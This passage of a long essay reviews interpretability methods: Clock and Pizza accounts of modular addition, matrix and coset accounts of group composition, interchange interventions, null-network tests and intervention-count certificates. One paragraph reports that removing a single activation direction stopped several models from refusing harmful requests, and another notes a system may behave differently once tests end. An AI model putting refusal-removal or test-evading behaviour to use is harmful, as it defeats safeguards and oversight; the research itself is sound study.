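$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

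*w* is the angle of one step round the circle. The table shows the score each method gives to the correct answer, 2, for four sums on the 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Hours between the inputs | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

For 10 + 4, the midpoint is exactly at the centre, and the Pizza gives every answer a score of 0. A clock with an odd number of hours has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. The network normally avoids these errors by combining circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be close together on another.

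Zhong and colleagues distinguished the networks in two ways. They measured how the scores respond to small changes in the position of each input. The Pizza averages the positions first, so a given change has the same effect whichever input is changed, but in the Clock the effects usually differ. The effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the standard one. They also compared the formulas with the scores of the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%.

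If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain about 80% of the variation in its scores, because the factor that separates the two formulas is never negative. The 75% fit is therefore about what we should expect if the Clock account is wrong and the Pizza account is right, though it might have satisfied someone who had considered only the Clock. Nanda's 95% is clearly higher, which suggests that the Clock account was right for the original network. Zhong and colleagues' standard transformer also used the Clock.

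So the later work did not overturn the account of that network, but it refuted the idea that networks generally do modular addition this way. Zhong and colleagues gradually restored attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, with possible hybrids in between. Many networks seemed to use neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in clear circles, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. These percentages depend on the range of settings the researchers chose and on a strict test for circles, which a network might fail by mixing two circles together. They do not show how common each method is in ordinary training.

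### Attempts at one description, and confirmations

Both methods start with circles and end with the cosine of the same angle, so researchers have looked for a description that covers both. In earlier work, one-layer networks without attention used every distinct frequency available, about half the number of hours on the clock, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews these differences and argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits.

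A more abstract account is harder to refute by studying another network, but it also predicts less. For example, an engineer can't use a description that fits both the Clock and the Pizza to predict whether nearly opposite inputs will give weak answers, because only the Pizza has that problem.

Other studies have found the trigonometric pattern again. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, a kind of image-generating network, that had learned modular addition with pictures of numbers. The model turned the pictures into periodic signals and combined them in a way that the trigonometric identities described well. This supports Nanda and colleagues' account, since the network differs greatly from theirs. However, it mainly supports the part that Clock and Pizza share, because a Pizza network also produces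 the cosine and sine of the sum, though weakened for some pairs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, extended the account to ordinary addition in three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds round as it moves forward, and proposed that the models add by applying the Clock method to it. Their interventions gave strong evidence that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction. In an online summary with the same title, they reported testing the helix on five further tasks. It had a causal effect in all five, but in three it did worse than a summary of the activations that assumed no particular shape, so it probably leaves out some of the structure.

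This account seems to differ from Anthropic's, but the two concern different models and may partly agree. On a circle with ten steps per turn, numbers with the same last digit fall on the same point. Position along a helix's axis records a number's size, so a helix could supply both an exact last digit and a rough size. Testing this would require applying both methods to the same model.

### Combining rearrangements

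The disagreement about group composition is harder to settle. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form a group called S5. A network trained on S5 receives two rearrangements and has to output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the trigonometric account to such groups. Mathematicians can represent each operation *a* by a matrix *ρ*(*a*), a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the operations. On this account, the network turns its inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by

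$$Q_{abc}=\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr)$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the diagonal. When *c* is the right answer, the last matrix undoes the other two and the trace is as large as it can be. On a clock, the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by an angle *θ* is 2 cos *θ*, so the score is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), exactly twice the Clock score. Modular addition is therefore a special case of the new account.

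Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, gave a different account of networks trained on S5. Cosets are equal-sized bins that divide up a group. For example, we can sort the 120 rearrangements of five cards into five bins of 24 according to where the ace ends up. The researchers noticed that the inputs to one unit were nearly constant within each of six bins of 20. They then measured how much sorting into bins reduced the variation in each unit's activations. For over 99.2% of the units in the layer they studied, some way of sorting was informative, and for most of those it removed nearly all the variation.

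Bins are enough to do the task without multiplying matrices. If the first rearrangement moves the ace to position 4, and the second moves whatever is in position 4 to position 2, together they move the ace to position 2. Repeating this for the other cards gives the full combined rearrangement.

Much of the evidence for one account also fits the other. In the simplest matrix for a rearrangement, each entry stands for one card and one position, and is 1 if the card lands there and 0 if it doesn't. Each entry therefore also records whether the rearrangement belongs to a certain bin, so an investigator who finds these values in a network has found both matrix entries and bin labels. The accounts differ over what the network does with the values, and a good fit to the values doesn't show which account is right. Wu and colleagues later gave a further account of similar networks.

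*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers a proof that networks trained on this task learn to organise their weights by such matrix representations. That supports part of what Chughtai and colleagues claimed. But the proof is about what the weights represent, so it could hold even if the coset account describes the computation better.

### How much pessimism the record supports

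These cases resemble those on Laudan's list less than they first appear to. The aether was part of a theory that passed demanding tests but was false about what it described. Nobody had published and checked a detailed Newtonian account of the orbit network before Vafa and colleagues proposed and tested the idea. The claim that Claude adds by carrying digits came from the model's own output. Nanda and colleagues' account did pass demanding tests, and it still seems true of the network they studied. The dispute over group composition may yet provide a proper example, because the accounts disagree about how similar networks do the same task. But it is not clear which account is false, or whether different networks use different methods.

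The record therefore gives more reason to doubt two particular inferences. One is inferring a network's method from its success at a task, which failed for the orbits and probably for Claude. The other is assuming that an account of one network applies to others trained on the same task, which failed for modular addition even when the other networks had nearly the same design.

This record does not show how often either step fails. All four cases are here because someone revised or disputed a claim, so they have the defect that Lewis found in Laudan's list. If researchers had made eight such claims, four revisions would be a failure rate of 50%, and if they had made 400, it would be 1%. The confirmations do not supply the total, because they too are examples that happened to attract attention. Authors who look for trigonometry are also more likely to find it than a method that nobody has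 described. Some of the patterns that interpretability methods find appear even in networks with random weights.

The cases are also not independent. Three of the four concern arithmetic or a generalisation of it, and several researchers worked on more than one study. Chan and Nanda worked on both the trigonometric account and its extension to groups. Liu worked on both the Pizza study and the follow-up to the orbit study, and Tegmark on both the Pizza study and the helix study. A weakness in one group's preferred methods could affect several cases at once, and so could the unusual number of neat solutions in clock arithmetic. We can therefore infer little from the record about claims on other subjects, such as how a language model decides to refuse a request.

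A realist can also point out that parts of the Clock account survived. The Pizza kept the Clock's circles and final cosine, and the matrix account of groups contains the Clock as a special case. Structural realists find this kind of continuity in physics, and it makes the history of modular addition look more like refinement than like the loss of the aether. But the surviving structure also made the mistake possible. The network with fixed attention had circles just as clear as the standard network's, and anyone who inferred the Clock from them would have been wrong about that network. Continuity is therefore a reason to trust only what the rival accounts share, not the step they dispute.

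The speed of correction is ambiguous too. The Pizza paper appeared five months after the trigonometric account, whereas physicists relied on the aether for most of a century. Quick revision might mean that new accounts of networks are unreliable. It might equally mean that small networks are easy to retrain and examine, so errors don't last. Large language models are harder to retrain and examine. Few people outside Anthropic could have repeated its study of Claude, so an account of such a model may go uncorrected because nobody else has been able to check it.

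The record is more useful for showing where to look when judging a new account than for estimating the odds that it will be revised. A reader should ask whether the evidence comes from the network in question or from a similar one, and whether the account fits better than its closest rival would. The Clock account's 75% fit, for example, looked respectable until someone worked out what the Pizza account predicted.

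## Testing the claim by intervening on the internals

Two accounts that fit a network's outputs equally well may predict different outputs after someone changes a value inside it. On the input (1, 1), setting the second middle unit to 0 changes the counting network's output from 0 to 2 but leaves the comparing network's output at 0. On the input (0, 1), the same intervention leaves the counting network's output at 1 but changes the comparing network's output from 1 to 0.

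Setting the unit to 0 tests what it contributes to the output, but not how the network computes its value. If the counting network's second middle value were instead the smaller of the two inputs, it would still be 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four ordinary inputs, and setting it to 0 would have the same effect each time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that something cancels the count when both inputs are on, but it doesn't support any particular formula for computing the unit's value.

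Zero is also an arbitrary choice. Some units never take the value 0 in normal operation, so forcing them to 0 may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to their function. Experimenters often use the value the unit takes on a different input instead.

### Interchange interventions and the indirect-object task

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a donor. The experimenter runs the network on the donor and records the activations of some chosen components. They then run it on the base, overwrite those components with the recorded values, and let everything after them run as usual. If an account claims that a set of components *S* holds a variable *v*, then giving *v* the donor's value in the account should have the same result:

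$$N\bigl(x;\ h_S\leftarrow h_S(x')\bigr)=A\bigl(x;\ v\leftarrow v(x')\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the base, *x′* the donor, *N* the network's output, *A* the account's output and *h<sub>S</sub>* the activations of *S*. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two sides match. *MIB* used this method to look for the carry.

The result depends partly on how the experimenter scores it. Setting the counting network's second unit to 0 at (1, 1) is an interchange intervention with (0, 0) as the donor. Suppose there are two accounts of the first unit, one that it counts the inputs that are on and another that it only records whether any are on. The first predicts an output of 2 and the second an output of 1, so the actual output of 2 favours the first. But exclusive-or is a yes-or-no task, so an experimenter might reasonably treat every output above one half as a yes.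 Both accounts then get a perfect score on every interchange between the four inputs.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory behind these experiments as a way to avoid "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings. Roughly, an account is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing a step in the account has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The journal version (Geiger, 2025) uses the theory to describe circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, steering and many other existing methods in common terms.

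Much of the evidence on language models comes from one small task, indirect-object identification. In an example from *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and explained how GPT-2 small does it with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven main classes. Among these, name-mover heads get the right name to the output, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one. The circuit did well on tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, but Wang and colleagues said the same tests showed gaps in their understanding.

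### When several circuits fit

Researchers can find a circuit first and then ask what it computes, or choose an algorithm first and then search the network for parts that carry it out. Either method can give more than one answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a very small system. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. One way to look for the circuit is to set everything outside a candidate to 0 and check that the output is still correct. The circuit {*A*} passes, and so do {*B*} and {*A*, *B*}, so this test of faithfulness can't rank the full circuit above the two that leave out half of it. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the full one and leaves a tie between {*A*} and {*B*} that no preference can break if it treats the two units alike.

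The number of faithful circuits grows quickly with redundancy. With ten copying units instead of two, 1,023 circuits would pass, and ten would tie for smallest. According to *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 when they searched toy networks exhaustively. They found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks, and many incompatible circuits remained after they selected for both faithfulness and minimality.

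An interchange intervention does distinguish the three circuits. If we copy *A*'s value from a run where *X* was 1 into a run where *X* is 0, the system outputs 1. If only {*B*} mattered, it would output 0. The same experiment on *B* rules out {*A*}, so only {*A*, *B*} fits every result. Adding experiments can never increase the number of accounts that fit perfectly, so the only drawback of testing several candidates further is the time it takes. We knew in advance which experiments would help in this example, but in a large network a backup pathway might be active only on certain inputs, and finding the intervention that reveals it is an open problem.

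### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Researchers who start from an algorithm face a different difficulty, because the network might spread the carry over a whole layer instead of keeping it in one unit. They therefore first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the layer's activations into a new set of values, one or more of which should represent the carry. They swap those values, apply the map in reverse, and run the rest of the network.

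Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm that gives the same outputs, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations, and that the later layers can produce every output from some setting of the activations.

The estimating adder shows why. It never carries, but suppose one of its layers has different activations for each of the 10,000 problems. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the problem as 47 + 38, compute that the carry is 1, and put a 1 in the place reserved for the carry. When the experimenter changes the 1 to 0, the reverse map can produce activations that make the remaining layers output 75. This is the output the carry account predicts, but it occurs because the map computed the carry. The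 carry probe had a similar fault, since it could compute the carry from the digits, but here the false account also passes an intervention test.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also used flexible maps to reach over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on small networks with random weights. For language models with random weights, the same accuracy measure was 100% on the indirect-object task, which those models cannot do. Their maps also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task.

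Sutter and colleagues report that the problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums. But that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's work as part of that evidence. Researchers may therefore miss a real mechanism if they allow only linear maps, although they can find one that isn't there if they allow any map. There is no principled way yet to decide how much to restrict the maps between those extremes.

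The maps still carry some information, because as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to fit the algorithm to the models perfectly. A map's simplicity may therefore be better evidence than its score. Anyone who reports a high interchange-intervention accuracy should say what kind of map produced it and what score the same kind of map reaches on a random network.

### Testing against a null network

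That last comparison is the main practical recommendation of *Dead Salmons*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some could seem predictive by chance alone.

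The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. Each could affect the carry account:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, for example because someone checked a thousand units for the carry and reported the best one.
- Misspecification: even the best account of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when the best carry account predicts only 60% of interventions.
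- Non-identifiability: incompatible accounts fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim: someone shows that a probe can read the carry and concludes that the network uses it.

Ordinary statistical care deals with estimation error, and a suitable control often exposes a mismatch. *Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and traces it to two sources. *Underspecification* occurs when the data constrain explanations too little, so many of them fit. It mainly affects probes and other methods that look for predictive patterns, and the remedy is to restrict the explanations researchers may propose, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. *Overdetermination* occurs when the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient on their own, like *A* and *B*. Restricting explanations to small circuits doesn't help in that case, and the remedy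 is to perform more varied interventions. Flexible alignment maps don't fit neatly into this division. They belong to a causal method, but they fail because researchers permit too many explanations, so the remedy is to restrict the maps.

The control is a *null network*, which is known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and gets a score *T*. They then apply it to *B* null networks, for example copies with the weights randomised, and calculate

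$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of null networks that score at least } T}{B+1}$$

If three of 100 null networks do as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If a method fits all 100 random networks perfectly, as Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps might, the p-value is 101/101 = 1, and a perfect score on the trained network is no evidence. Twenty null networks are enough to get below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

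*Dead Salmons* applied the test to probes of BERT, an older language model. Probes of every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than guessing would. But their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of probes of 100 randomised copies of the model, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than those of the randomised copies.

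A third experiment shows why the choice of null matters. The researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places whose names it had read. They kept the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it first represents each word, but randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. So most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings. A researcher who compared the probe only with random guessing would have attributed all of it to the trained layers.

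A failed test doesn't show that the information is missing, because a randomised copy may contain it too. Passing isn't enough to show that an account is correct, either. The carry account might fit a trained adder far better than any random network, but if the estimating account fits just as well, the comparison with random networks doesn't help us choose between them.

### How much evidence a claim needs

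To tell rival mechanisms apart, an experiment has to produce different results under each. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out when a finite experiment can do this and how many trials it needs. The paper is a preprint, so its proofs and results have not yet been peer reviewed.

They begin with a claim about a mechanism, for example that swapping certain two attention heads changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time. An experimenter may stop at any point and assert the claim, but only by a rule that limits the chance of asserting it falsely to *α*, whatever the true mechanism is. He and colleagues call such a rule a certificate. How hard the claim is to certify depends on the most deceptive of the mechanisms that would make it false:

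$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\bigr)$$

*θ* is the true mechanism, and *θ′* is any mechanism for which the claim is false. Each *a* is one kind of experiment, *w<sub>a</sub>* is the share of trials given to it, and *P* gives the probabilities of its outcomes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one trial raises the log-likelihood ratio in favour of *θ* over *θ′*. *D\**, the *information distance*, is the average evidence per trial against the *θ′* that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the experiments as well as possible.

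If *D\** is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim reliably. Otherwise, any certificate that is sure to succeed in the end needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With *α* = 0.05, the evidence has to reach odds of 20 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 3, so the minimum is about 3 divided by the evidence per trial. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who starts with no knowledge of the mechanism can get close to this minimum when *α* is very small, by adjusting the experiments as results come in.

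For a single set of components and a threshold of 90%, the minimum is about 293 trials if swapping the set really succeeds 94% of the time (*D\** is about 0.010), and about 5,230 if it succeeds 91% of the time (*D\** is about 0.0006). Cutting the gap from four percentage points to one therefore raises the minimum roughly eighteenfold. The minimum isn't always a good guide to the number of trials needed in practice, though. In small networks with 42 candidate sets, He and colleagues needed about 1,280 trials for the four-point gap and 22,500 for the one-point gap.

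### Twins that behaviour cannot separate

The clearest case of a zero distance is a pair of four-unit networks that He and colleagues designed. In the recurrent one, each unit takes input from the other three and should switch on when an odd number of them are on. The units are right between 78% and 85% of the time. The other is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is randomly on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it with about 70% reliability.

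The experimenter sets the first unit of either network and reads an output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the output is the first unit again. Its starting value has reached it along three paths, and every other unit's starting value along two. A value that enters a test for oddness twice cancels out, so the output would equal the input if the units made no mistakes. With mistakes, it equals the input 57.8% of the time. In the chain, the output is the third unit, which receives the input through two unreliable copies and also equals it 57.8% of the time. The two networks match exactly for all 16 starting states, so someone who can only set the input and read this output gets no evidence about which network they have, however many trials they run.

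He and colleagues chose the pair because the networks differ in *integrated information*, a quantity that one disputed theory identifies with consciousness. It measures how much influence a system would lose over its own past and future states if it were cut in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits, while the chain has none because cutting the connections into its first unit removes none of that influence.

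This is stronger than the earlier observation that a feed-forward network can imitate a recurrent one, but the twins match only at a delay of two steps. An experimenter who could read the same units after one step or three would see differences. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward twin at any chosen delay, but the twin may be different for each delay and much larger. An experimenter can also easily tell the twins apart by recording their interior units. Recording one unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds in about four trials.

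Partial access can also leave the mechanism ambiguous. If the experimenter records all but one of the recurrent network's units for a single step, mechanisms with 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information can produce identical data. For some networks with two hidden units, longer recordings don't remove the ambiguity, but setting one of the hidden units once does. Researchers with a language model's weights can usually record whatever they like, but outside auditors often can't, and they may need one particular measurement more than they need additional tests.

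### Equal accuracy and unequal circuits

He and his colleagues then measured circuits in networks that had learned their tasks. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd, and all 30 were right every time.

The researchers swapped the values of units partway through a string to find which units carried the running answer. Suppose the base begins 100, which has an odd number of ones, and the donor begins 110, which has an even number. The network processes the base's first three digits, some of its units are given the donor's values, and it then processes 001. If those units carry the running answer, the network should output "odd", as it would for 110001, instead of "even". The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of three-digit base, donor and ending.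 They defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of units whose swap succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had a circuit of three, and one had a circuit of four.

They did the same for the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small and five models that had the same design but different random seeds. All six preferred the right name to the wrong one at least 98.9% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports only 79.7% for GPT-2 small with its own scoring, so accuracy on this task depends on the scoring method.) The circuit had two heads in each of the five models and three in GPT-2 small.

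Those three heads are consistent with the 26 that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how the model does the task from start to finish, while He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that would make the model give the donor's answer when swapped at the last word of the prompt. The rest of the circuit could still be needed to supply those three heads with information and to act on their output.

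The count of three heads also depends on the choice of threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, just over the threshold. At a threshold of 95%, the smallest sufficient set among the 14 heads the researchers examined most closely would have four heads. Certifying that three heads were enough took a median of about 94,000 interventions, compared with 391 for a model whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time. Researchers who report a circuit's size should therefore also report how far its score is from the threshold.

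The usual practice is to score circuits on a batch of prompts and report any that clear the threshold. When every candidate's true score was at least half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice still led to a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, because some candidates passed by chance. The certificates accounted for the number of candidates and produced no such errors in 3,600 trials on the language models.

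### Registering claims before testing them

No table of exact answers exists for larger models, so He and colleagues tested their method on them by making predictions. They used seven language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and three tasks: indirect objects, capitals of countries, and multiple choice. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and measured them in a pilot study. They then registered claims of the form "at most *k* heads suffice", along with the number of interventions they expected each claim to need, and tested the claims on new prompts.

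Tests certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the registered 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a further sample of prompts.

The success rate of nearly 99% is weak evidence of how often claims about circuits are right in general. He and colleagues registered a claim only if a set of heads had already passed the threshold in the pilot, so the registered claims were already likely to hold up. Their result is good evidence that a careful pilot can predict which claims will hold up and how much work it will take to check them. A team that registered accounts before looking inside the model would face a much harder test. The three claims that weren't certified were not refuted, because the procedure can only certify a claim or leave it undecided.

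Showing that no smaller set of heads suffices, the counterpart of the adder's minimality claim, takes many more interventions than showing that at most *k* heads suffice, which requires only one successful set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower bounds matched, giving the exact number of heads needed. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models needed exactly three.

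The method also works for directions in a model's activations. In five models, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction stopped the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 such requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterwards. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if its first twelve tokens (words or parts of words) contained a refusal phrase, so a model that had lost only its usual refusal phrases and declined in other words would have counted as complying.

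All these results apply only to inputs like those tested. A sealed machine may change its behaviour once the tests are over. A contributor to the discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* similarly points out that a causal abstraction may hold on every input tested and fail on the next. Testing a random sample of prompts makes such a failure unlikely on other prompts from the same source, but gives no assurance about prompts from a different source.

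### A sufficient circuit and an algorithm

Certifying that a small circuit suffices does not establish which algorithm it runs. In terms of the adder example, He and colleagues certified versions of the location claim, and sometimes the minimality claim, but tested nothing like the carry claim. The 30 recurrent networks may all keep a running record of whether the count is odd and differ only in how many units they spread it over, a possibility the experiment was not designed to test. If so, they follow the same method, although an engineer describing them part by part would say their mechanisms differ.

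The indirect-object experiments leave a similar question open about what the swapped heads carry. In each pair, the base and donor differed only in which name they repeated. Suppose the base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the donor has "Mary gave" instead. Swapping the right heads changes the answer from Mary to John. Those heads might carry the name to output, the name to avoid, or only the fact that the repeated name came first. The distinction matters because Wang and colleagues attributed moving the correct name and suppressing the wrong one to different heads.

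A donor with new names would help distinguish the possibilities: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The table shows what each possibility predicts when the base is the sentence about Mary and John.

| What the swapped heads carry | Donor that repeats "Mary" | Donor that repeats "Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| The name to output | John | Tom |
| The name to avoid | John | No clear push towards either Mary or John |
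| Whether the repeated name came first or second | John | John |

No number of trials with the original kind of donor would distinguish the rows, because all three predict the same answer. Under He and colleagues' own theory, this is because those experiments have an information distance of zero for a claim about which of the three the heads carry. Researchers have to think of the rival possibilities before they can design an experiment to distinguish them.

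## Checking the inference on systems whose mechanism is known by construction

Intervening on a network provides more evidence about it but doesn't reveal the right answer. Experimenters who build a system themselves already know its mechanism, so they can check directly whether a successful account is correct. Some of the clearest checks of this kind come from neuroscience, where researchers also infer mechanisms from activity and behaviour.

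### Fitting models to simulated neurons

Nerve cells send signals as brief pulses called spikes. In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, Genkin and Engel (2020) asked whether a model that predicts spikes well also describes the process that produced them.

In Genkin and Engel's framework, a cell's firing rate depends on a hidden quantity that moves like a ball on a hilly track, rolling towards the nearest valley while random jolts push it about. The shape of the track is the hypothesis about the mechanism. One valley means that activity fluctuates around a single level, and two mean that it switches between two levels. Genkin and Engel chose a shape, simulated spikes from it, and had a program adjust a model's track step by step to make those spikes more probable.

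Partway through the fitting, the model's track often matched the true one closely, but the program then began to fit chance details of the spikes and added features that the true track lacked. The usual safeguard, choosing the version of the model that best predicts spikes held out from the fitting, didn't reliably prevent this. Scores on the held-out spikes improved quickly and then levelled off, and the versions along this plateau predicted almost equally well although their tracks had different shapes. The best predictor's track matched the true one for some simulated data sets but had spurious features for others, because the held-out spikes contain chance details too.

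The predictions of these rivals differ, but too little to detect in a realistic amount of data. When Genkin and Engel gave the program fresh spikes at every step, which imitates having unlimited data, it reliably recovered the true shape.

With limited data, they recommend fitting models to separate samples and comparing models of equal complexity, because true features should appear in every sample while features due to chance should differ. This method identified the right shape in their simulations, and they then applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where it favoured a shape with two valleys over a shape with one. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* (2021) extended the method to processes that change over time, and *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) applied it to the premotor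 cortex. The true shape is not known for a monkey's brain, so confidence in those results rests partly on how the method did in simulations.

Consistency across samples removes only some errors. If two mechanisms predict the same spikes, or if the framework can't describe the true mechanism, the same wrong answer could appear in every sample. Retraining a network from several seeds has a similar limit, since an investigator who misreads one copy may misread them all in the same way.

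### Recognising an architecture

Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brains by showing both the same pictures and measuring how well the network's activations predict the brain's. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) starts from the finding that networks with very different designs predicted recordings from macaque monkeys about equally well. In three of the four visual areas examined, the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. This could mean that the designs are equally good models of the brain, or that the scores can't be used to tell good models from bad ones.

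Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. Of the six designs they used, three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. The others were a recurrent network, a transformer, and a "mixer", which combines information within and between patches of the image. Each design served in turn as the target, and all six were candidates. The candidate with the target's design was usually a copy trained from a different seed. The researchers recorded from 3,000 units in each layer of the target while it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects.

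One common score uses linear regression. For each unit in the target, a program finds the weighted sum of a candidate's activations that best predicts that unit's activations, then measures how well the predictions correlate with the real ones on other images. The candidate with the highest median correlation ranks first.

The right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers of three of the targets. Someone who relied on the scores for ResNet18, a convolutional network, could have concluded that it was most like CORnet-S, the recurrent network. That would be a mistake about mechanism, because ResNet18, unlike CORnet-S, does not feed information back to earlier processing stages. Neuroscientists have drawn conclusions about the brain from similar evidence. Kar and colleagues argued in 2019 that part of the visual system has recurrent connections,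 partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

Another score, centred kernel alignment, measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. It ranked the right design first for every target tested, although some wrong designs came close. Han and colleagues measured how clearly a score separates the right design from the wrong ones with an identifiability index:

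$$\frac{\text{score of the right design}-\text{mean score of the wrong designs}}{\text{score of the right design}+\text{mean score of the wrong designs}}$$

If the right design scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is about 0.14. An index of 0 means the right design scores the same as the average wrong one. The result depended heavily on which images the networks saw, so two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same target just by using different images.

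The test was also easier than any comparison with a real brain, because the recordings had no noise and the right design was always among the candidates. Without the right design, a wrong one would still have ranked first, and the ranking would not have shown that the right one was missing, which is Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives.

The recordings in these tests were passive, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, allowed themselves any experiment they liked. They used popular neuroscience methods to analyse a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. The methods found structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip organises its processing. Jonas and Kording were questioning the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data, and their result suggests that better data alone would not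 be enough. However, a chip differs from a brain in many ways, so a method that fails on one could work on the other.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

A computer chip is a poor stand-in for a language model, but researchers can build transformers with known mechanisms too. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Here is one that works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

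```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. The next line lists, for every position, that position and all earlier ones. The last line averages the marks over the listed positions. The table shows how the program processes the text "xacx".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
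|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
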